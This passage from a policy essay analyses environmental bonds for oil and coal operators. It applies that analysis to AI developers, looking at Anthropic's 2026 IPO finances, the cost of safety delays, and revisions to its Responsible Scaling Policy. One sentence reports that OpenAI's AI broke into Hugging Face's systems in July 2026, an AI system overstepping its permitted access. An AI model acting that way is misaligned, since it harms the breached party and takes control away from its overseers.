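Many governments therefore ask for a bond before drilling starts. The company can deposit cash or other assets, which it gets back once it has finished the job safely. Companies with few assets usually buy a surety bond instead (Boomhower, 2015, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*). The company pays a premium to an insurer, called the surety, which promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the company goes out of business and leaves damage behind. If the surety has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the company (Higginbotham, *Oil and Gas Bonds*), though a bankrupt company may have little left.

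The surety stands to lose money, so it has a reason to find out how the company behaves. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the surety bases the premium on the company's safety record and its ability to pay for a clean-up. On a $25,000 bond, an operator with a 2 percent chance of abandoning its wells this year would cost the surety $500 in expected claims, and one with a 20 percent chance would cost it $5,000. The second will pay far more, if any surety accepts it. Boomhower notes that when the surety cannot observe how careful a company is, the premium works only as a tax. It discourages companies from operating but does not make the remaining ones more careful.

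### How large the bond must be

The desperate developer in the earlier example is worth 100 if it survives, and its chance of surviving is 20 percent if it complies and 80 percent if it does not. Suppose its owners deposit a bond B from their own money, which they get back if the company keeps the condition, even if the company then fails. If the company breaks the condition, the regulator punishes the breach with probability p and the owners lose the bond, whether or not the company survives. Complying is then worth 20 to the owners and breaking the condition is worth 80 − pB, so they comply only if pB is at least 60.

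If the regulator punishes 90 percent of breaches, a bond of 67 is enough. A fine would have to be 83, because the regulator can collect it only in the 80 percent of cases where the company survives. If the regulator punishes half of all breaches, the bond has to be 120, which is more than the company would be worth even if it survived. Owners with that much to spare could have used it to keep the company in business during the delay. A regulator therefore has to demand the bond early, while the company can still raise the money.

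A bond's advantage over a fine also depends on whose money is at stake. If the company funds the bond from assets that lenders would otherwise take after a failure, the owners would lose that money anyway, so the bond deters them no better than a fine. With a surety bond, the surety bears the loss when the company fails, unless it has taken collateral or a personal guarantee from the owners. The public still gets its money, but the bond affects the owners mainly through the premium and the surety's terms.

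A bond also makes the regulator's own promise easier to keep, because the regulator can take a deposit made years ago without closing the company. But officials can still be lenient earlier, when they decide how large a bond to demand and what to accept in place of cash.

### The Texas bonding requirement

Texas had required bonds from some oil and gas producers since 1991, and in 2001 it extended the requirement to all of them. According to the Texas House Research Organization, operators needed a $25,000 bond for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. For a time, Texas law also let operators pay a nonrefundable annual fee of 12.5 percent of the bond instead. Paying that fee, $3,125 on a $25,000 bond, gave an operator no additional reason to plug his wells, because he would not get the money back by doing so.

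Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the wider requirement. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. Renewal dates depended on when a company had first applied for a licence, so for a year some companies had bonds while otherwise similar ones did not need them yet. Boomhower compared the output of the two groups in the same months. He also compared how many companies left the industry before and after the change, and used Louisiana producers as another comparison group in case something other than the Texas rule had affected the whole industry.

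The requirement raised the share of companies leaving that year by 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10 percent. The comparison with Louisiana showed an increase of 7.5 points. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* also tracks companies that were already producing before 1997. The table shows the percentage that left each year, with years running from March to February.

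| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

A fifth of Texas operators earned less than about $27,000 a year, hardly more than the smallest bond. The companies that left were smaller and more likely to have poor environmental records. Some would probably have closed within a year or two anyway, which would help explain the low rates in 2003. But the largest companies' rate also fell that year, so the bond was not the only cause.

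Becoming bonded reduced output by about 5 percent among the smallest 80 percent of companies, while the largest companies' output did not change. In the year the rule took effect, the smallest three-fifths of companies also transferred 15.6 percent of their leases to unrelated operators, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

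Before the bond requirement, companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged "orphan" wells a month. Afterwards they abandoned about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison. Small drillers accounted for the fall in violations, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. This fits the theory, because small drillers were the most able to escape their debts through bankruptcy.

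The evidence on pollution is somewhat weaker than the evidence on output. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he compared statewide totals before and after the change. He did check the other rules the Texas regulator changed in 2001 and 2002, and found them mostly procedural. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from companies taking more care and how much from careless ones leaving. The public benefits either way, but a company closing because it cannot get a bond is not evidence that a desperate company will comply with a condition.

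These results are surprising given how small the bonds were. Boomhower put the state's cost of plugging a well and cleaning up the site at about $14,300 in 2012 dollars. Ten abandoned wells would therefore cost the state $143,000, but the bond was only $25,000, so an owner who compared only these sums might still walk away. Much of the effect probably came from sureties refusing operators they did not trust, or charging them heavily. Texas can also claim an insolvent producer's assets ahead of secured lenders, so an owner could not keep everything from the state by pledging it to a bank.

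### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Federal law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to guarantee the cost. But it lets states accept some companies' own promises to pay, a practice called self-bonding. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a company needed a history of solvency to qualify and at least one of the following: a credit rating of "A" or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the country.

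Self-bonding saved companies the surety's premium, but it also meant that no surety scrutinized them or would pay if they failed. A state can collect on a self-bond only if the company can still pay. A self-bond would therefore work like a fine for the desperate developer, and would have to be 83 instead of 67.

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, then the three largest American coal companies, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016, according to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *GAO Says Get Rid of Self Bonding*. Together they had about $2.2 billion in self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016). Regulators then had to ask companies that were short of cash for real security.

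Wyoming Public Media (2016) reported that Peabody told the bankruptcy court it could not keep operating its mines if it had to secure the full amount. Three states settled for much less. If Peabody abandoned its obligations while in bankruptcy, Wyoming would receive $127 million, New Mexico $32 million and Indiana $17 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The total of $176 million was about 15 percent of Peabody's $1.14 billion in self-bonds.

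Wyoming made a similar deal with Alpha, which secured $61 million of the company's $411 million in obligations there. The federal government found that the state had failed to require adequate bonding, according to WQBE's *Alpha Natural Resources Bankruptcy Plan Hits a Snag*. Interior Department officials threatened to block the transfer of Alpha's federal mining leases unless the company replaced its self-bonds with secured financing, and Alpha agreed, according to Wyoming Mining Association's *Bankruptcy court approves Alpha Natural Resources bankruptcy plan, ends self-bonding*. Wyoming had meanwhile adopted policies that lowered its estimates of the amount of bonding that companies needed, much as the Bank Board had loosened its accounting for savings and loans. Critics doubted that Alpha could fund its $400 million in commitments, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported.

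Arch's plan for leaving bankruptcy replaced all $485.5 million of its self-bonds in Wyoming, according to Earthjustice's *Environmental Groups Applaud Decision to Replace Self-Bonding with Stronger Protections*. A lawyer for a local landowners' group said Arch had shown that a company could replace its self-bonds and keep its mines open. This casts some doubt on Peabody's claim that full security would have shut its mines. But companies usually shed debt in bankruptcy, so Arch may have been able to afford full security as it left bankruptcy even though Peabody could not as it entered.

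By 2017 self-bonds had fallen to $1.2 billion, or 12 percent of all guarantees for restoring coal mines, according to IEEFA, a research group that studies energy finance. GAO recommended ending the practice. A landowners' organization argued that the companies still using self-bonds had good credit and could afford surety bonds, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*. Peabody's experience supports making the change while they can, because a surety will charge much more once it expects a company to fail. But sureties can fail too. They guaranteed about $8 billion of coal clean-up, and GAO questioned whether they could all pay if the industry declined sharply.

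### Small firms and small bonds

In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for drilling, proposed cutting the bond that covers all of an operator's wells in a state from $500,000 to $25,000, according to KUNC's *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (2026). The bureau said the cut would improve access for small operators and that it could still demand larger bonds from risky companies.

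Bonds can shut out careful small firms. Suppose an operator earns $5,000 a year before clean-up costs, which average $1,000. Checking a small company takes the surety almost as much work as checking a large one, so it charges $6,000. The operator closes, although its wells were worth running. The Texas results suggest this was not typical, since the companies that left tended to have worse records and others took over most of their production. But Texas had more than 8,000 operators and could lose hundreds of them without losing much oil. Driving out two or three companies would matter far more in an industry with only a handful.

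Most bonds are too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared 13 states and found that in 11 of them the required bond would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. The federal bureau puts the average cost of cleaning up an abandoned well at about $71,000, according to Utah Public Radio's *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions* (2026). An operator that abandoned a hundred such wells under a $25,000 statewide bond would lose the bond and avoid about $7.1 million in clean-up costs.

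Some companies buy up old wells in these conditions. Remnant arrived in New Mexico's oil fields in 2015, acquired several hundred ageing wells and filed for bankruptcy within four years, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to companies with low revenue. Transferred wells are also less likely to be plugged. A bond that was large enough for a well's original owner may be far too small by the time the well reaches its final one.

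Inflation also reduces how much clean-up a bond can cover if nobody raises the amount. In September 2026 New Mexico's State Land Office raised its bonds for the first time in 40 years, from $10,000–$25,000 to at least $150,000, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). Plugging a single abandoned well there usually costs at least $100,000. Industry groups argued that the office had no authority to make the change, so the office asked a court to rule on the question.

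### Estimating the harm

A bond meant to pay for repairs has to match their likely cost. Regulators can estimate plugging costs fairly accurately, because a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater help predict them. Wider damage is much harder to estimate. Boomhower put the damage and the state's plugging costs together at $119,900 per orphan well, but about nine-tenths of that was the risk to groundwater. The groundwater figure relied on a survey of what Texans would pay to avoid contamination and on 24 confirmed cases over ten years, and he advised caution in using it. A regulator setting a bond for a new kind of AI model would have even less evidence.

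A regulator can set a bond meant only to deter without estimating the harm. The figure of 67 for the desperate developer came from what its owners would gain by breaking the condition and from the chance of punishment. But the regulator would have to estimate the company's chances of surviving with and without a delay, which the company knows better than the regulator does. The company has reason to claim that a delay would hardly hurt it while the regulator is setting the bond, since that makes the bond smaller, and to claim the opposite after a failed test.

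## Does a leading AI developer's survival depend on breaking safety conditions?

The desperate developer in the worked examples has only a 20 percent chance of surviving if it complies. Outsiders can now test whether one leading AI company, Anthropic, is in that position, because it filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it in November and went public on 19 November.

### Anthropic's income, cash and bills

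Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It was $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A main cause of the loss was $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term deals, at much higher prices than under long contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

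Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The flotation then raised $81 billion, WPXI reports. The company may have received less than that, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

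Anthropic's financial commitments are much larger than its cash. In an amendment to its prospectus dated 10 November, it reported commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The original prospectus left the total blank, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals named in the prospectus and arrived at roughly $800 billion. Lower totals in earlier press reports covered fewer deals or counted them differently.

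Anthropic must pay many of its computing bills whether or not it uses the capacity, while most of its customers pay only for what they use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers who pay by usage supplied about 80 percent of first-half revenue, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that two customers account for about a fifth of current revenue.

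NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments. Anthropic also warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default under its financing agreements. These warnings are weak evidence that a default is likely, because companies going public commonly list a great many risks, as an IPO expert told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list even included the possibility that insurers could not cover an AI catastrophe.

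In its prospectus, Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

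### Why the $80.7 billion loss is mostly an accounting entry

The $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, is less dangerous than it looks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to a change in the estimated value of financial instruments, mainly bonds that investors could convert into Anthropic shares.

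Such a loss can arise when a company borrows $100 and lets the lender take 10 shares, worth $10 each at the time, instead of repayment. The company records a debt of $100. If the shares rise to $50, the lender's claim is worth $500, and the company records a loss of $400. The existing owners do lose something, because the lender will get $500 of shares for $100. But the company has as much cash as before, and it recorded the loss because investors thought the company was worth more.

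Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. The pattern continued after June. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports a nine-month net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was this kind of adjustment. A regulator would be wrong to read the headline loss as a sign of distress.

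### What a delay might cost

How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how close its rivals are. According to WPXI, Dario Amodei says that American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. A six-week delay would therefore use up part of a typical lead, and a six-month delay would probably use up all of it.

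Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model raised revenue by 30 percent from the day of release, and a delay only postponed that gain, a six-week delay would cost $2.3 billion in revenue and a six-month delay $10.2 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so the losses after these costs would be nearer $1.5 billion and $6.7 billion.

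The longer delay could also drive customers away. If Anthropic began with a three-month lead, a six-week delay would halve that lead, but a six-month delay would put it three months behind. If another 5 percent of its current revenue moved to a rival in each of those three months and stayed away for a further year, Anthropic would lose an additional $11.9 billion in revenue, or $7.8 billion after the same costs. The six-month delay would cost about $14.5 billion altogether, or 11 percent of the cash Anthropic held in September. If customers left four times as fast, it would cost about $38 billion.

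The 5 percent is a guess. Customers who switch to Anthropic's latest model when it appears might have stayed without it, so the figure of 80 percent from new models doesn't show that customers abandon old ones much faster. The third quarter is a better clue. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's then, yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by almost half. Revenue had grown 145 percent in the quarter before, so having weaker models may have lost Anthropic a lot of revenue, though a shortage of computing capacity could also explain some of the slowdown.

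A delay in training costs less than a delay in release. Less than a third of Anthropic's first-half spending on computing went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. The company uses the same pool of chips for all this work and has had more demand than it could serve. During a training delay, it could therefore rent some of the idle capacity to customers, or buy less short-term capacity, which is expensive.

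### Running out of cash and losing position

None of these costs would bankrupt a company with $132 billion. The danger comes after September 2027, when payments due through the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic can make those payments only if its revenue keeps growing, and losing its lead might stop that growth.

The table shows how long Anthropic's cash would last in two bad cases. In the first, revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. In the second, revenue halves at once and never recovers. Both cases assume that computing costs equal the commitments due, that other costs stay at about $30 billion a year (close to the third-quarter rate), and that Anthropic raises no more money and cancels nothing. The last column adds the whole $81 billion from the flotation.

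| Annual revenue | Shortfall in first year ($ billion) | Yearly shortfall after that ($ billion) | Cash lasts, September cash only | Cash lasts, with flotation money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 33 | 79 | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| $34 billion | 67 | 113 | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

Even if a delay halved Anthropic's revenue overnight, the company would have more than a year and a half to respond. Some of the commitments in its total are also relatively easy to escape. The deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, becomes cancellable on 90 days' notice early in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. But most of the other large contracts cannot be cancelled this way, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of expected payments outside the official total.

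Anthropic in late 2026 therefore looks much more like the healthy developer in the earlier examples than the desperate one. It could survive a six-month delay. The delay might cause it to lose its place among the leaders, and if that place justifies $900 billion of commitments, losing it could eventually make the company insolvent. But investors, suppliers and managers would have time to renegotiate, cut research or find a buyer, and the outcome would depend on much besides the delay.

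A smaller developer is less able to survive a long delay. The company described at the start has $2 billion in cash and loses $500 million a month. It would spend $750 million during a six-week delay and survive. A six-month delay would require $3 billion, so the company would have to raise another $1 billion while its model was failing a safety test, and investors might reasonably refuse. The same condition can therefore bankrupt a smaller company while a larger one absorbs the expense, even though the smaller company's model may be less dangerous.

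OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware reports that it filed confidentially for an IPO, and Yeni Şafak reports that it plans to wait until 2027 to list, so the public cannot make the same calculations for it.

A regulator would also be reluctant to threaten a company as large as Anthropic with closure, because closing it would spread losses widely. Google and Amazon each own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. The International Monetary Fund fears that disappointing AI profits could lower share prices, make debts harder to repay and keep promised revenue from arriving, according to Yeni Şafak. A very large fine would be a more credible threat, because Anthropic has $132 billion in cash and could pay the fine and remain open.

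### What happened when developers did delay

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training or releases several times. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it paused further work on its most capable models and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

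Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited its own staff's use of another. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

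These decisions count against the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. Both companies delayed their most important products, and neither collapsed in the following weeks. But both still had other models to sell, and both chose when to stop. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after going public, when it had plenty of money, and three weeks after launching two new models. A condition that took effect when a rival was ahead and cash was short would be a much harder test.

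Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of its announcement. Investors would probably have sold if they had expected the delay to ruin the company. But the rise is poor evidence that delay would do little harm, because it was a one-day move in shares that had traded for less than two weeks, and other news may have caused it. Amodei's essay also called for the whole industry to slow down. Investors who thought this likely might have expected Anthropic's rivals to lose time too, which would make its own delay less harmful.

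Losing six weeks may matter more than it would have a year earlier. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of lost work equals about 12 weeks of progress at the previous year's pace. Whether Anthropic falls further behind depends on whether its rivals have sped up as much.

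### Survival claims that a regulator cannot check

A developer that has failed a test can tell the regulator that a six-month delay will put it out of business. If the regulator grants a waiver in response, a healthy company has as much reason to make this claim as a desperate one.

Suppose one in five developers asking for a waiver really would fail without one. If all of them say they would, the regulator learns nothing from the claim, and each claim still has a 20 percent chance of being true. Suppose the regulator then requires audited accounts, which support the claim for 90 percent of the desperate companies and 10 percent of the healthy ones. Among 100 applicants, 18 desperate and 8 healthy companies would pass. A claim that passed would be true about 69 percent of the time, but almost a third of the waivers would still go to companies that did not need them.

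A regulator could check a claim that the company will run out of cash by asking for bank balances, a month-by-month forecast and every large contract, including the terms on which the company can cancel or postpone payments. Those terms matter because a total such as $900.9 billion mixes bills due next year with bills due in 2045. The regulator would also need the loan agreements, since a delay might breach a lender's terms long before the company ran out of money.

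The most useful evidence for judging a company's claim about lost position is what it wrote before it had a reason to exaggerate. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned its computing purchases around a growth rate it had only about a one-in-ten chance of falling below, EconoTimes reports. If Anthropic still plans this way, it should be able to survive any delay that hurts it no more than growth at that rate would. But its purchase commitments have since risen from $55 billion to about $314 billion, so a regulator would need to see the current plan.

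Usage records would also help, because they show how quickly customers left when a rival released a better model and how many came back. Anthropic's own delay will provide more evidence if its 2027 revenue can be compared with the forecasts it made before November. A developer that has already waited six weeks without visible harm will find it harder to argue that six more would be fatal, although the second six weeks could do more harm than the first if a rival overtakes it in between.

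Going public makes it riskier for a developer to exaggerate its financial trouble to a regulator. A listed company would struggle to keep a claim that it was about to fail from its shareholders, and its share price would fall. If it told investors something different, it would risk lawsuits. A private company can more easily tell the regulator it is about to fail while showing investors a confident forecast, though the regulator could ask to see that forecast.

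Even with better information, a regulator could not always tell whether a developer's survival depends on breaking safety conditions. The developer's managers may sincerely believe that a three-month lead decides which companies survive, and nobody can prove them wrong in advance. The regulator must then decide how much weight to give their fear, knowing that it will end up excusing the companies that express that fear convincingly.

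### Regulation as protection for incumbents

Some critics suspect that leading developers such as Anthropic exaggerate the dangers of AI to promote safety rules that would hurt smaller competitors more than themselves. If every new model needed outside testing that cost $20 million, Anthropic could pay with less than three hours' revenue, while a start-up with sales of $40 million a year would need six months' revenue.

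Anthropic has a commercial reason to want protection from competition. Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that open models processed more than half of the text traffic on one developer platform in August, up from 13 percent in April. A rule that slowed the release of open models would help Anthropic even if it did nothing for safety.

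Amodei proposes a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before newly trained models may help build their successors. The wait could erase a company's lead if it applied only to that company, but the leaders would stay ahead if every company had to wait.

But the same request makes sense for a company that sincerely wants to slow down, because it is more likely to survive a delay if its rivals have to wait too. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if others do. That position fits both a careful company that fears being overtaken and a leader that wants to keep its lead.

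A rule's details are better evidence of whom it favors than its supporters' motives are. A requirement that applied only to the most capable models would burden Anthropic and its closest rivals first and exempt the $40 million start-up. Requiring the same paperwork from every developer would weigh more heavily on the start-up. Amodei's proposals would cover advanced models used inside companies and let regulators block training, which could cost Anthropic more than firms that only adapt existing models. The critics' case would be stronger if the final rules exempted what the leaders were already doing and imposed new costs mainly on those trying to catch up.

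## Company promises to stop: Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote most of the safety conditions that have governed them so far. Because a company can rewrite its own conditions instead of breaking them, these policies are the weakest form of conditional requirement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example, belonged at ASL-3 and needed stronger security and tighter controls on use. Anthropic promised that if its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would stop making them more capable ("pause the scaling") or delay releasing them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*,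 a later statement, the company called this promise perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of compute, the tests should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but it would be tested again by 396 units, well below 600.

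If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume once it had put the safeguards in place, or had shown the test was too cautious and replaced it. It also allowed itself to loosen the rules, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic made two less prominent promises that dealt with the pressures that make a developer break a condition. It said it would manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", the kind of preparation that lets a company survive following a strict rule. In a footnote, it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as a reason to accept danger from its own.

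### Changes before 2026

Anthropic soon began to adjust the policy's details. After the first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, according to its record of the policy's updates. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, because the company could not predict abilities that precisely. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below.

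The main promise remained after these changes. In the summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But version 2.2 also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that risk. The change came in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The explanation may be right, but relaxing a standard in the month it takes effect gives outsiders less reason to trust the company's next one.

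The ASL-3 condition still seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters for dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company also says it could meet the standard at reasonable cost, so ASL-3 never tested whether Anthropic would keep an expensive promise.

### What version 3.0 replaced

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's next, more demanding threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy took effect and dropped the general promise to pause.

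Anthropic's main reason was that rivals might not stop. It argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to provide. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers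 was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have formally kept the old promise by defining the higher levels in ways that were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the promise's purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information. The policy first defined "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

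Anthropic still promises to delay such models in some circumstances:

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
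| Any other situation, including a careless rival close behind | No |

If Anthropic had a three-month lead and needed six months to make its models safe, the first promise would expire about halfway through. This would probably be common, since Amodei estimates that American developers seldom lead by more than a few months. The second promise depends on every close rival providing strong evidence of safety. If there were four such rivals, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of providing it, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four would.

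Like Karnofsky's escape clause, the new policy releases Anthropic when a careless rival is close behind. The remaining promises apply mainly when waiting would hardly reduce Anthropic's chance of survival. Version 3.0 also has no equivalent of the promise to keep the company's finances ready for a pause.

The Roadmap's softer goals can still produce results. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters, by January 2027, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October. But it chose a goal it had "moderate confidence" of reaching, and it graded the result itself.

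### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some revisions strengthened it. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints four of the company's seven directors, the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations where it had made no promise, though it had always been free to do that.

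The July revision changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which a steady rate of progress does not indicate.

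In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the models Anthropic had a week after this change. It agreed that their catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's estimate for October was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the threshold is a doubling, the range spans it, so honest experts could disagree about whether the condition applies.

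Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

In November, just before going public, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Crossing the research threshold would commit Anthropic to better security, closer monitoring and outside review, but would commit it to a delay only in the first two situations in the table. Later that month, Amodei announced a training delay, which he described as a proactive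 step, not a response to an incident, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### Critics and defenders of the change

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, counts version 3.0 as evidence against Anthropic's claim to put safety first, because it abandons the company's promise to slow or stop on its own. He also cites the company's comment after September's White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including strict filtering of biology questions and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

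Amodei's list shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. It doesn't address Calvin's complaint that the company is now free to decide otherwise.

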